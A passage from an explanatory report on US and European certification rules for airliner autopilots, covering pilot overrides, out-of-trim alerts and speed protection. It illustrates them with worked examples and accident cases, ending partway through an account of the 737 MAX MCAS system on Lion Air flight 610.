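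Where the range exists, the circular does not allow sustained force below the threshold to create a potential hazard. For example, the FAA says automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that makes the airplane move unacceptably when the autopilot later disconnects. The agency says a sustained force may be small and slow. A pilot may apply it by accident, or on purpose to "assist" the autopilot, as the Greek captain probably did near Bucharest.

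The circular defines an override as an action *intended* to prevent, oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing, but its guidance on sustained force extends the term to accidental force. A pilot who leans on the column while reaching for a chart does not intend to override the autopilot, but the stabilizer will move just as far as if he did. An autopilot can measure only the force, and by covering both cases the FAA avoided an argument over what the pilot intended.

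### Autopilots that stay engaged under force

A manufacturer may also build an autopilot that no amount of force on the controls will disconnect. Some aircraft have what the FAA calls a "supervisory override", which lets the pilot overpower the autopilot's servo and maneuver the airplane. When the pilot lets go, the autopilot resumes control in its previous modes. The A300-600's override in landing and go-around modes worked this way.

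For this kind of autopilot, the FAA requires that the airplane not be in a potentially hazardous state if the pilot overrides the autopilot and then abruptly lets go of the controls. Pressing the disconnect button after an override must cause no more than a minor transient in normal conditions. The circular also mentions sudden overrides, such as when a pilot obeys a collision avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend at once, which usually calls for a rapid and forceful movement.

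In control wheel steering, the autopilot moves the control surfaces in response to the pilot's pressure on the wheel. These provisions do not cover that mode because the pilot is in control. The FAA advises that pressure alone should not switch an autopilot into the mode except while the autopilot is capturing an altitude or course.

An autopilot that stays engaged gives the crew less information than one that disconnects. Disconnection sets off the warning in paragraph (j), so both pilots know at once that one of them has to fly the airplane. It also normally stops the autopilot from trimming. If the autopilot stays engaged, the designer has to stop the trim separately and decide what to tell the crew. The FAA allows the manufacturer to reduce the hazard with "an appropriate alert and flightcrew procedure".

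### Twenty pounds for ten seconds

This example uses invented figures to show what the provision on sustained force is meant to prevent. An airliner is flying level at 200 knots, in trim, with its autopilot holding altitude. The autopilot disconnects at 25 pounds of force. Below that, each 10 pounds of push moves the elevator one degree nose-down against the combined resistance of the feel springs and the autopilot. As in the example at the start of the report, one degree of stabilizer has the same effect as two degrees of elevator, and automatic trim moves the stabilizer a quarter of a degree per second. Each degree of unbalanced elevator immediately changes the load on the airplane by 0.1 g, although a real airplane would respond more gradually.

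The pilot pushes with a steady 20 pounds for ten seconds, then presses the disconnect button and lets go. On one design, automatic trim keeps running during the push, while on the other it stops as soon as it senses the pilot's force.

| Moment | Trim keeps running | Trim stops during the push |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the push | 2° nose-down, 0.8 g | 2° nose-down, 0.8 g |
| After 4 seconds | Balanced, 1.0 g | 2° nose-down, 0.8 g |
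| After 10 seconds | 3° nose-up, 1.3 g, 54 feet low | 2° nose-down, 0.8 g, 320 feet low |
| Just after release | 5° nose-up, 1.5 g | Balanced, 1.0 g |

The angles in the table are the net effect of the elevator and stabilizer, expressed in degrees of elevator.

For the first ten seconds, the airplane whose trim keeps running appears to behave better. It drops no more than about 70 feet, because the stabilizer is canceling the pilot's push. After four seconds the push has no net effect, and the load then rises above 1 g although the pilot is still pushing forward. When he lets go, all 5 degrees of stabilizer trim act at once. If he takes three seconds to react, the airplane will by then be climbing at nearly 3,900 feet per minute and still pulling up.

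The airplane whose trim stops descends in response to the pilot's push. It loses 320 feet and is descending at about 3,900 feet per minute when he lets go. That is a large departure from the selected altitude and could be fatal near the ground. But the pilot caused it, can see it on his instruments, and takes over an airplane that is in trim. When he releases the column, the load returns to 1 g, as he would expect.

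Only the second design passes paragraph (l). The first fails because, after ten seconds, the airplane will climb unexpectedly if the pilot relaxes their grip. The extra half g from letting go at 200 knots might be a minor transient, but aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed. If the stabilizer moved as far at 350 knots, letting go would produce about 2.5 g, more than the 2.28 g that injured four people near Westerly.

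The force threshold protects a pilot who reacts to the rising nose by pushing harder. To keep 2 degrees of nose-down effect while the trim runs, he would have to add 5 pounds every second. He would reach a 25-pound threshold after one second, when the stabilizer had hardly moved. He would reach a 33-pound threshold, as on the A300-600, after 2.6 seconds, and a 50-pound threshold after six seconds, when the stabilizer had moved 1.5 degrees. A steady push of 20 pounds never reaches any of these thresholds, so the rule also needs its provision on sustained force.

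### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Unlike the 1968 circular, the current one calls for a flight evaluation of override, which includes these steps:

- The pilot applies force in each axis in which the autopilot is supposed to disengage, such as pitch and roll. He repeats this with the force building up faster each time, and the testers observe the airplane both when he applies the force and when he removes it.
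- If several autopilots can be engaged together, so that the pilot has to push harder, the testers evaluate that case too.
- The pilot pushes or pulls in pitch with too little force to disconnect the autopilot, and the testers check that automatic trim behaves as the guidance requires.
- If no force will disconnect the autopilot, the pilot overrides it "for an extended period of time" and then presses the disconnect button. The testers assess the jolt and whether any alert came in time to be useful.

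The testers should consider the effects of speed and altitude throughout. These steps match the accidents fairly well. Applying force at increasing rates would test for the behavior of the Falcon 900, whose autopilot gave way when the captain's pull turned its motor too fast. Removing the force, and disconnecting the autopilot after a long push, would have revealed the problem with the A300-600's trim.

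The FAA doesn't say how long "extended" is, and the length could decide whether a design passes. The stabilizer at Nagoya reached its limit in 17 seconds. An autopilot that trims at a quarter of that rate might seem harmless after ten seconds but leave the airplane badly out of trim after a minute. The FAA expects the manufacturer to agree with it on test methods early in the project, so they presumably settle the length of the push then.

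Most of the evidence for an autopilot's approval can come from a mix of analysis, laboratory work, simulation and flight tests. The FAA neither requires nor recommends flying into severe turbulence or wind shear to evaluate an autopilot, and considers a simulator more appropriate. During the drafting of the rule, one member of the working group worried that the agency would accept only flight tests for several of its paragraphs, especially in icing. The FAA replied that the rule does not require a particular method. For changes to existing airplanes, the agency would consider service history if the manufacturer could show that the history was relevant.

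Service history is weak evidence about overrides because pilots rarely attempt them and usually recover when they do, as three A300 and A310 crews did before Nagoya.

European guidance on override comes from the same source. EASA's *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the proposal that led to the new European rule, bases both the rule and its guidance on text that the joint working group drafted and a JAA group reviewed. The guidance consists of two documents of acceptable means of compliance (AMCs), which EASA intended to cover every type of flight guidance system then known. Because of this common origin, a manufacturer can probably use one series of override tests for both authorities.

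EASA's proposed rule was closer to the American one than the JAA's earlier version was. It used the grades "minor" and "significant" for transients, but left their definitions out of the rule. It also limited disturbances affecting "the control or flight path", while the American paragraphs (c) and (d) limit only the flight path's response. The European wording better fits a case like Bucharest, where the column jerked back in the captain's hands before the airplane had moved much. The FAA's definition of a transient also mentions control, so the difference may have little effect.

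EASA's proposed rule on override kept the working group's phrase "unsafe condition". The FAA's phrase, "potential hazard", covers more, so a manufacturer that has satisfied the American wording should also satisfy the European one.

### Thrust levers

Paragraph (m) extends the principle to automatic thrust, which the old rule did not cover. The crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while automatic thrust is operating, and doing so must not create a potential hazard. Under the circular, a pilot should be able to do this with one hand.

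The FAA said a pilot may need to push the thrust levers without switching the system off, either to change thrust at once or because the disconnect control has failed and force is the only option. Its examples of potential hazards were an uncontrolled change in thrust and, on airplanes with engines below the wings, a rapid, unexpected change in pitch. Added thrust caused such a pitch change at Nagoya.

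In the flight test, the pilot overrides the thrust levers with one hand while flying with the other. The result must be safe both during the override and after the pilot releases the levers. At Tahiti in 1993, the problem came at release, when a lever slipped from the first officer's hand just before touchdown. Under the current guidance, automatic thrust may stay engaged or disconnect during an override, but the crew must have adequate notice if it disconnects.

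### Why the FAA did not forbid overrides

The FAA rejected a general prohibition on overriding the autopilot because force may be a crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency maneuver. It therefore neither required manufacturers to make overriding impossible nor left the design alone and told pilots never to do it. Paragraph (b) exists because the disconnect button can fail, and force may then be the pilot's only option.

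Paragraph (l) does not fully guarantee that pilots can overpower the autopilot as a last resort. Paragraph (m) requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, but no paragraph requires the same for the control column. An airliner's autopilot that held the column rigid would not create an out-of-trim condition, because the pilot could not move the elevator at all. The FAA would surely object to such an autopilot, and it could argue that a rigid column becomes a hazard as soon as the disconnect button fails. But it would have to rely on the meaning of "potential hazard", whereas the rules for small airplanes and helicopters explicitly address overpowering the autopilot.

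An industry safety program went further than the rule. SKYbrary's *SE032* describes a "safety enhancement", a measure recommended to reduce fatal accidents from loss of control. It called for regulations and guidance under which autopilots in new designs would yield to significant manual force, for example by disconnecting. The entry lists the measure as completed, with the revised section 25.1329 and its circular as the result. The rule requires only a safe outcome, and the part about disconnecting is in the nonbinding guidance. This is consistent with the measure, which was to "ensure or encourage" these features.

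The same measure also called for an autopilot's monitors not to disconnect it when it is properly correcting a deviation. The MD-11's elevator monitor, which could apparently trip with or without a pilot's pull, shows why both aims belong in one document. Unlike a monitor that only compares elevator positions, a threshold based on measured force can distinguish a pilot's pull from most other causes of a mismatch.

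### What "potential hazard" leaves to judgment

The FAA declined to list all the states that count as potential hazards, but said in its 2004 proposal that the term covers anything that could significantly reduce safety margins or invalidate an assumption in the safety assessment of the airplane's systems. The second criterion is more demanding because an override can meet it even if nothing happens on the test flight. For example, if the assessment assumes that a pilot can always recover from a disconnection at any speed, an override that makes recovery doubtful breaks that assumption.

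The potential hazard may become a real one when the autopilot disconnects, the pilot lets go or something else fails. Engineers therefore have to work out what would follow from each of these events at the worst moment of the override. They can calculate this once they know how far the stabilizer can move. Stopping the trim is an attractive solution partly because the stabilizer then does not move, which makes the answer simple at every moment.

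The FAA gives one force for some airplanes and none for landing, and it does not say how long a sustained push lasts. In 2004 it advised evaluating paragraph (l) in normal conditions, meaning ordinary weather with no failures, although its main argument for allowing overrides was that a crew might need them after a failure. The rule itself has no such restriction, and paragraph (e) would still limit the jolt from a disconnection outside normal conditions to a significant one. But a manufacturer that followed the advice closely could test overrides only in normal conditions, when pilots need them least.

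The allowance for alerts and procedures gives manufacturers the most latitude. The circular accepts them as a way to reduce the hazard when an autopilot stays engaged, but doesn't mention them in its provision on force below the disconnect threshold. Read literally, it would let a manufacturer build an autopilot that never disconnects under force and whose trim runs against the pilot, provided that a suitable alert sounded and the manual told the crew what to do. Alerts and procedures would not justify the same trim behavior on an autopilot that disconnects at 25 pounds. This difference has no basis in physics and may be a drafting accident.

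The Nagoya crew overrode their autopilots despite a written caution. But the airplane had no working alert for the trim during that override, so the accident does not show that an alert and a procedure together would fail. The certification office decides whether that combination is enough, and the circular does not bind the office either. If the FAA learns that a design could follow its guidance and still not comply with the rule, it can require more evidence or a design change.

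## Warning the crew of an out-of-trim airplane

An airplane can go out of trim even if the pilot never pushes on the controls. When ice, uneven fuel or a dead engine pulls it to one side, the autopilot steers the other way, often so smoothly that nobody in the cockpit notices. If the pull keeps growing, the autopilot eventually reaches the limit of its control and disconnects. The pilot, who may not have been touching the controls, must then apply the force the autopilot was applying. The second part of the reform was meant to warn crews before the autopilot disconnected.

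### Ice on Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer 120, a twin-engine turboprop, was approaching Detroit from the Cincinnati area. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999), its autopilot disconnected at 4,000 feet during a left turn. The airplane rolled almost upside down and dived into the ground near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.

The airplane was flying slowly with its flaps retracted, and ice was reducing its lift and adding drag, according to the FAA's accident summary, *Embraer EMB-120RT*. The crew had not switched on the de-icing boots, the inflatable strips that break ice off the front of the wings. The NTSB found that this was consistent with the airline's procedures and that the pilots probably did not think much, if any, ice was building up, according to the FAA's *Comair Findings*. The same type of airplane had been involved in six earlier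 icing events.

The ice was a thin, rough layer. The NTSB (1998) blamed the accident on the FAA's inadequate standards for flight in icing, including its failure to require safe minimum speeds. The Board did not include the autopilot in its probable cause, but the analysis in its report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), discusses it prominently. As the left bank steepened beyond what the autopilot would normally command, the autopilot was steering right to stop it. At about 45 degrees of bank, the autopilot disconnected automatically, removing that correction.

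The Board thought that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the problem in time to speed up, because they would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the right to keep the airplane from banking too far left. With the autopilot engaged, the only sign of this correction was a small movement of the wheel, which nobody was holding.

The NTSB concluded that turboprop pilots should fly by hand in icing conditions, and that a warning when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's limit might have let the crew avoid the upset. The second conclusion led to recommendation A-98-098, which the FAA later paired with the wrong accident. The Board was right to say only "might", because ice had already reduced the margin above the stall and a warning would not have restored it.

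Four years later it nearly happened again at the same airline. On 19 March 2001, Comair flight 5054 was flying from Nassau to Orlando with the autopilot engaged when it met icing at about 17,000 feet, according to the Air Line Pilots Association (2002). The autopilot kept trimming nose-up as the airplane slowed, then suddenly disconnected. The crew regained control at 10,000 feet, but the tail was substantially damaged. AIN's *Icing and Autopilot related Incidents* adds that Comair's Embraer pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel it turn, because the airplane had no alert to tell them it was moving.

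### The gap the FAA admitted

The FAA addressed this problem in the interim with its 1999 policy statement, ANM-99-01, which became final on 22 February 2001. In the final version, the FAA said it had expected crews to recognize that something was wrong through training and procedures, a dedicated failure alert, or cues from the airplane itself, such as a rising nose or a change in engine sound.

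The agency now thought that the third source was unreliable. It gave two reasons:

- Some autopilot failures tilt the airplane too slowly for anyone to feel.
- An autopilot in normal operation can hide a change in how the airplane handles. The FAA's example was ice that gradually reduces the effect of the controls until the autopilot has no more control to use. It disconnects, and the crew receives an airplane that is out of trim, close to the stall and flying badly.

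The example closely resembles the Comair accident, though the FAA did not name that accident. The agency acknowledged that neither its rules nor its guidance covered such cases in any detail. The old rule on malfunctions did not help much, because in the icing example nothing in the autopilot had failed.

The FAA therefore asked for an audible and visual caution whenever conditions could make it unsafe to keep using the autopilot, or could leave the pilots with an upset that took exceptional skill to handle. The possible triggers were an autopilot near the limit of its control, an out-of-trim airplane, fast trimming, speeds that were too high or too low, and unusual bank or pitch. Where possible, the caution should come early enough for the crew to put their hands on the controls and correct the problem before the autopilot disengaged.

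### "Bark before bite"

Engineers call such an alert "bark before bite". It became part of the permanent guidance when the FAA rewrote its advisory circular to accompany the 2006 rule. Three situations may call for an alert:

- The autopilot has been holding a roll command for some time. Ice on one wing, uneven fuel or uneven thrust could be the reason, and the airplane may roll when the autopilot lets go.
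- It has been holding a pitch command for some time, for instance because automatic trim has failed. The elevator is then carrying a load that the stabilizer should have taken over, and the nose may rise or drop sharply on disconnection.
- The airplane has gone beyond the bank or pitch angles that the autopilot is designed to command. Something is then overpowering the autopilot, whatever the cause.

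Comair flight 3272 would have met the first description and then the third. The second condition is the same mismatch between elevator and stabilizer that a pilot can produce by pushing on the column, but here it occurs without a pilot pushing.

The FAA prefers an autopilot that stays engaged while the airplane is out of trim, because disconnection removes the only thing holding the airplane steady. If the design includes an automatic disconnection, the alert should come early enough for the crew to recognize the problem and disconnect by hand. Automatic disconnection at a fixed bank angle protects the airplane from a faulty autopilot, but in ice it may happen when it is most dangerous.

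In 2000 the FAA ordered what looks like the opposite for one small turboprop, the Mitsubishi MU-2. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes the directive, which required a system that would disconnect the autopilot before it could trim the airplane nose-up into a stall. The two approaches are consistent if timing is what matters, because the pilot gets an airplane that is still easy to fly only if the autopilot disconnects early. AIN asked why the same protection was not important for two other turboprops, the Embraer 120 and the ATR 72. The FAA's reasoning about the MU-2 seems to apply to them as well.

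Some functions put an airplane out of trim on purpose, and the FAA does not want alerts for these. Before an automatic landing, an autopilot may deflect the rudder to line the airplane up with the runway, or trim slightly nose-up to prepare for the flare. Other functions hold rudder to counter a failed engine or move the stabilizer as speed changes. Alerts for these functions would sound in routine operation, and crews would learn to ignore them. The FAA suggests informing the crew about these functions through ordinary mode displays instead.

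### The seconds an alert saves

When an autopilot disconnects without warning, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong before acting. The FAA's standard tests assume a delay between recognizing the upset and acting of three seconds in cruise and one second on approach. They assume no such delay below about 80 feet during landing.

Pilots also need time to recognize a failure. In 2004 the FAA wrote that this normally takes less than one second, but its current circular treats one second as the normal minimum in failure tests. Manufacturers are expected to justify a shorter time. Slow failures can take much longer to notice. In cruise, pilots may not recognize a gradual roll for a significant time unless the airplane has a bank alert.

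In a hypothetical case, an autopilot is countering a tendency to roll caused by ice. When it disconnects, the airplane rolls at a steady 10 degrees per second until the pilot acts, so each second of delay adds 10 degrees of bank.

| Situation | Delay | Bank if wings were level | Bank if already turning at 25 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, no alert | 4 seconds | 40° | 65° |
| Approach, no alert | 2 seconds | 20° | 45° |
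| Pilot alerted, hands on the wheel | 0.5 seconds | 5° | 30° |

In cruise, the unwarned pilot who was already turning ends up banked more than 60 degrees. The FAA has classed failures that cause that much bank en route as "hazardous", which is worse than even the looser limit on disconnections allows. Below 1,000 feet the threshold for that class is 30 degrees, so the approach case would fail there too.

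If the airplane has a "bark before bite" alert, the FAA drops the assumed delays from this test. The crew's procedure is to grip the controls firmly, disconnect the autopilot and retrim. They still need time to hear and understand the alert, but the autopilot is flying the airplane during those seconds. When it disconnects, a pilot is already holding the wheel and expecting a pull.

This rewards manufacturers for fitting an alert, since a design that would fail with a four-second delay may pass without the delay. It also makes the test result depend on the crew responding to the alert. If the pilots are talking to air traffic control, or think the alert is false, the autopilot may disconnect while nobody is holding the controls. The airplane will then roll as far as it would have without the alert.

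### Two Boeing 737s that became too slow

Two events after the new rule took effect show how much the alert's usefulness depends on what triggers it. Both involved Boeing 737s designed under the older rules. In each, the autopilot followed the radio beam down toward the runway while the engines stayed at idle and the airplane slowed. A slower wing produces less lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the beam, and automatic trim moved the stabilizer nose-up to match.

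On 23 September 2007, a Thomsonfly 737-300 was approaching Bournemouth, England, when its automatic thrust disengaged with the thrust levers at idle. The crew had not commanded this and did not notice it. The speed fell about 20 knots below the reference speed for landing before the captain took over and applied full thrust. The nose then rose to 44 degrees above the horizon, and the speed dropped to 82 knots. Pushing on the column had little effect until the crew recovered control. They landed safely on a second approach.

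Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the extreme nose-up stabilizer setting and maximum thrust from engines below the wings together overwhelmed the elevator. Thrust and trim had combined in the same way at Nagoya. The only sign of the original problem was a flashing red light. The same light flashed amber whenever the speed strayed from the selected value, so pilots presumably saw it flash fairly often. The investigators concluded that the warning had worked as designed but had not alerted the crew.

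They recommended that Boeing and the FAA study that warning, and that EASA check whether its standards ensured suitable alerts when automatic flight controls, including automatic thrust, disengaged. They also asked Boeing to clarify in its stall recovery instructions that pilots might need to trim nose-down to regain pitch control.

The second crew had less height in which to recover. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a 737-800 from Istanbul, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly read minus 8 feet. The automatic thrust system used that reading and reduced the engines to idle, as if the airplane were about to touch down. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, and kept the airplane on the radio beam to the runway.

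The crew had some signs of trouble. The display showed "RETARD", the landing gear horn had sounded earlier because of the false height, and all three pilots could see the airspeed falling. But they had joined the beam from above, so idle thrust looked normal at first. According to the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the accident, the crew's manuals did not explain that the automatic thrust relied on the left altimeter.

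The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at about 460 feet, with the speed nearly 40 knots below the selected value. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but automatic thrust was still engaged and pulled them back to idle while the captain was taking over. By the time the crew applied full thrust, the airplane had stalled too low to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

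The Dutch Safety Board recommended making the altimeter system more reliable and improving how automatic thrust responds to false heights. It asked Boeing, the FAA and EASA to assess an audible low-speed warning and to require it if it proved effective. Like the British investigators, it also wanted Boeing to review its stall procedure, including the use of the autopilot and the need to retrim.

An alert for a sustained pitch command would probably not have sounded on either flight. That alert detects a steady load on the elevator, and on both airplanes the automatic trim had moved the load to the stabilizer. The autopilot was holding an airplane that was nearly in trim for its speed, but the speed was dangerously low, and adding thrust would suddenly put the airplane badly out of trim. For this kind of reason, the 2001 policy had included low speed among the conditions for an alert, and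 the 2006 rule covers speed in a separate paragraph.

### Speed protection

Paragraph (h) of section 25.1329 applies whenever the autopilot, automatic thrust or flight director is in use. The airplane must have a means of keeping its speed within an acceptable margin of the normal range. If its speed leaves that range anyway, the airplane must have a means of preventing these systems from directing it toward an unsafe speed. The FAA considers any speed that would eventually lead to a stall unsafe.

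The requirement is based on the view that it is not enough for the crew to watch the airspeed indicator, a conclusion the FAA's Human Factors Team had reached in 1996. According to the circular, some existing systems stay engaged until the airplane slows to the stall. Ordinary stall warnings can also come too late.

In 2004 the FAA said it preferred a system that controls the speed itself, but it accepts three designs. The system may alert the crew and correct the speed, alert them and disengage, or alert them and continue as before. A low-speed alert should be both audible and visual. The FAA has accepted one that starts at about 1.13 times the stall speed in the landing configuration. Airliners normally approach at no less than 1.23 times the stall speed, so for a reference speed of 140 knots the alert would come at about 129 knots. The Bournemouth crew began their recovery about 20 knots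 below the reference speed, so this alert would have sounded roughly 9 knots earlier, when the stabilizer had moved less.

The choice of design matters most on approach. With the engines at idle, the autopilot can use only the elevator, which can't hold both the path and the speed. It can keep the speed by lowering the nose, which takes the airplane below the beam, or keep the path while the speed goes on falling. The FAA permits either, and also permits disengagement, as long as the crew gets an alert, because only more thrust will solve the problem. In the Turkish Airlines case, the error came from the automatic thrust, so an autopilot that protected the speed with pitch alone would have given the crew more time but lost height. A clear warning well above 460 feet would probably have helped more.

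### False alarms and busy crews

Five parties commented on the 1999 draft of the FAA's policy, and some of their objections were about the drawbacks of alerts. One commenter feared that crews would come to depend on them and watch the airplane less. The FAA replied that alerts for terrain and engine failure had not replaced vigilance, and that its new alert was an added safeguard for pilots who sometimes miss things. Neither side offered measurements. The crews at Bournemouth and Amsterdam were already depending on automation to watch the speed, which supports the FAA on the need for an alert but also shows that the commenter's worry was realistic.

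Several commenters pointed out that an autopilot must disconnect immediately when a servo fails, and that waiting for an alert would let the fault do more harm. The FAA agreed, and its final policy limits the alert requirement to conditions that last or build up over time. The draft had also called for an alert before any automatic disconnection, while the final version calls for one only before disconnections that would leave the pilots with an airplane that is hard to control.

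The commenters also complained that some of the triggers occur in normal flight, which would make it hard to design a useful alert without frequent false alarms. The FAA agreed that false alarms could prompt unnecessary action, and it left the thresholds to the designers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous out-of-trim condition arises once in a million flights and a false alert sounds once in ten thousand. Crews would hear a hundred false alerts for each real one, but a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would hear a false one only every 20 years, which is hardly a nuisance. If false alerts sounded once in a hundred flights, the same pilot would hear five a year and would have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

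False alarms also do less harm in some phases of flight than in others. In cruise, a needless alert means the pilot holds the wheel and perhaps flies by hand for a minute. Near the ground in cloud, disconnecting a healthy autopilot adds a task when the pilot is busiest. The FAA's treatment of excessive speed reflects the same concern. In level flight, it would rather let an airplane exceed its maximum operating speed by about six knots than have the autopilot climb away from an assigned altitude, where there may be other traffic.

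Several alerts at once can also hide the one that matters. In its policy, the FAA warned that a single cause could set off a "rippling" of alerts that masked or overrode the out-of-trim alert. At Amsterdam, the false height reading had already set off the landing gear horn, which did not help a crew who knew they were still high above the ground. Nothing alerted them that the same fault had affected the thrust. A low-speed alert would have been more useful than an altimeter alert because it would have pointed to the danger whatever the cause. This is a good reason to base alerts on the airplane's state and to have few of them.

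### Guidance and fleets since 2006

The FAA meant the 2001 policy to last only until it revised its advisory circular, which now contains most of the policy. The current edition, issued in October 2014 and amended since, added icing from large supercooled drops to its list of rare but normal conditions. If the autopilot needs large inputs to cope with ice during testing, the FAA expects the manufacturer to evaluate both the out-of-trim indication and what the airplane does when the autopilot disconnects. The FAA does not require pilots to switch the autopilot off in such weather, because it can help them, but designers should consider what the autopilot may conceal. The NTSB takes a stricter approach to the same problem, preferring that pilots fly turboprops by hand in icing.

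In 2010 the agency also strengthened section 25.1322, its general rule on cockpit alerts, to require that warnings and cautions reach the crew through at least two senses. For a new design, a flashing light alone would therefore not be enough as a caution that automatic thrust had disengaged, although the autopilot circular still describes a sound as optional for that event.

Paragraph (h), like the rest of the rule, did not require changes to most older airplanes, and the FAA allowed even some significantly changed ones not to meet it fully. An owner who replaces the autopilot on an older airplane without angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how close the wing is to stalling, does not have to add them. The FAA expects only the best speed protection possible without them. Many airplanes still flying in 2026 therefore depend on their crews to notice a falling speed, unless the manufacturer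 has added an alert or a directive has required one.

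## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim outside the autopilot rule

Paragraph (l) of section 25.1329 protects a pilot who pushes or pulls against an engaged autopilot. On the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines began receiving in 2017, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could also move the stabilizer against pilots who were flying by hand. MCAS played a part in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board, 157 people according to The Independent.

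### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is a version of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines have larger fans and redesigned casings, which Boeing's early tests showed would probably affect its handling near a stall. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's accident investigators, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT), describes the problem and Boeing's solution.

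The problem appeared at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air steeply and is close to stalling. FAA rules require the column to become harder to pull as the angle increases, because a column that becomes lighter makes it easy to pull too far. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which moved the stabilizer nose-down at high angles of attack so that the pilot had to pull harder.

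According to the KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like the previous 737 generation that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The FAA wrote in 2020 that in normal flight the airplane should never reach an angle of attack high enough to trigger MCAS.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds to improve the airplane's behavior near a stall. At high speeds the limit was 0.65 degrees. According to the KNKT, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full low-speed command took about nine seconds instead of just over two.

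### One sensor and a five-second reset

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one small vane on each side of the forward fuselage, but MCAS used only one per flight. It ran in whichever of the two flight control computers was active, and each computer used the vane on its own side. The left computer was active first after the airplane powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.

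Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. This reset MCAS, which issued a new command if the vane still indicated a high angle of attack after five seconds. Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to put the airplane fully back in trim, so that every new command would start with the airplane in trim.

A pilot who trimmed back only part of the way started the next cycle already out of trim. If he recovered 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, he would be 3 degrees out of trim after three cycles, more than any single command could have caused.

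MCAS reset only when the pilot trimmed or the indicated angle of attack fell, so a pilot who never touched the switches would have received only one command. The KNKT therefore lists leaving the electric trim alone as one of three ways out, along with trimming back completely each time and cutting power to the trim motor. A crew that did not know about MCAS could hardly have thought of leaving the trim alone, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from several countries, records a decision during certification to remove information about MCAS from the draft operating manual.

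### Why pulling no longer stopped the trim

All 737s have switches that cut off electric trim when it opposes the pilot's use of the column. For example, pulling back on the column stops electric nose-down trim. The NTSB mentioned this kind of protection on American airliners in its 1994 letter about Nagoya.

MCAS could not work with that protection in place, because its purpose was to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back. Boeing therefore modified the switches on the first officer's side so that pulling back did not interrupt the trim while MCAS was active. The normal cutout returned when MCAS stopped.

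Pulling on the column could still hold the nose up for a while, since the elevator can balance a moderately mistrimmed stabilizer. But MCAS responded to the angle-of-attack vane, and if the vane was wrong, it would keep commanding nose-down trim whatever the pilot did with the column. At Nagoya, by contrast, the autopilot had trimmed because the pilot was pushing the airplane off its path.

With one autopilot engaged on the 737 MAX, enough force on the column disconnected it, as did either pilot's trim switch. But force on the column did not stop MCAS, which ran only when the pilot was flying manually.

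The remaining protection was a pair of cutout switches behind the thrust levers. To use them, the crew had to recognize that the stabilizer was causing the trouble and recall the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Moving either switch to cutout removed power from the trim motor and stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the trim switches on the control wheels. The crew then had to move the stabilizer by turning a trim wheel by hand against the air load, which grows with speed and with the elevator's opposition to the stabilizer. It was therefore much better to trim back electrically first and use the cutout switches afterward, while the airplane was close to balance.

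### Lion Air flight 610

The airplane's left vane read about 21 degrees too high. An engineer in Denpasar had installed it the day before to fix an earlier fault, and the KNKT could not determine whether his installation test had been successful. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then used the cutout switches and landed safely. Their reports did not mention that they had used the switches or that a stall warning had sounded.

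Flight 610 was the airplane's next flight. The flight data recorder gives the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down trim. When the flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33 Universal Time, MCAS ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of MCAS starting but did not use his trim switch until it stopped. The crew soon extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, then retracted them. The voice recorder captured no discussion of why.

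Starting at 23:25:27, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up. Reversing the movement took longer than the movement itself, because with the flaps up the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. After one six-second activation, the captain trimmed for eight seconds, which moved the stabilizer from 4.67 to 6.27 units. He mostly kept it above 5 units, and the airplane stayed controllable.

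The captain didn't tell the first officer how much he was trimming. The first officer was finding and then reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the faulty vane had also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong and set off his stall warning. At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over.

| Time | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Stabilizer position recorded | Pull on the column |
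|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not reported |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

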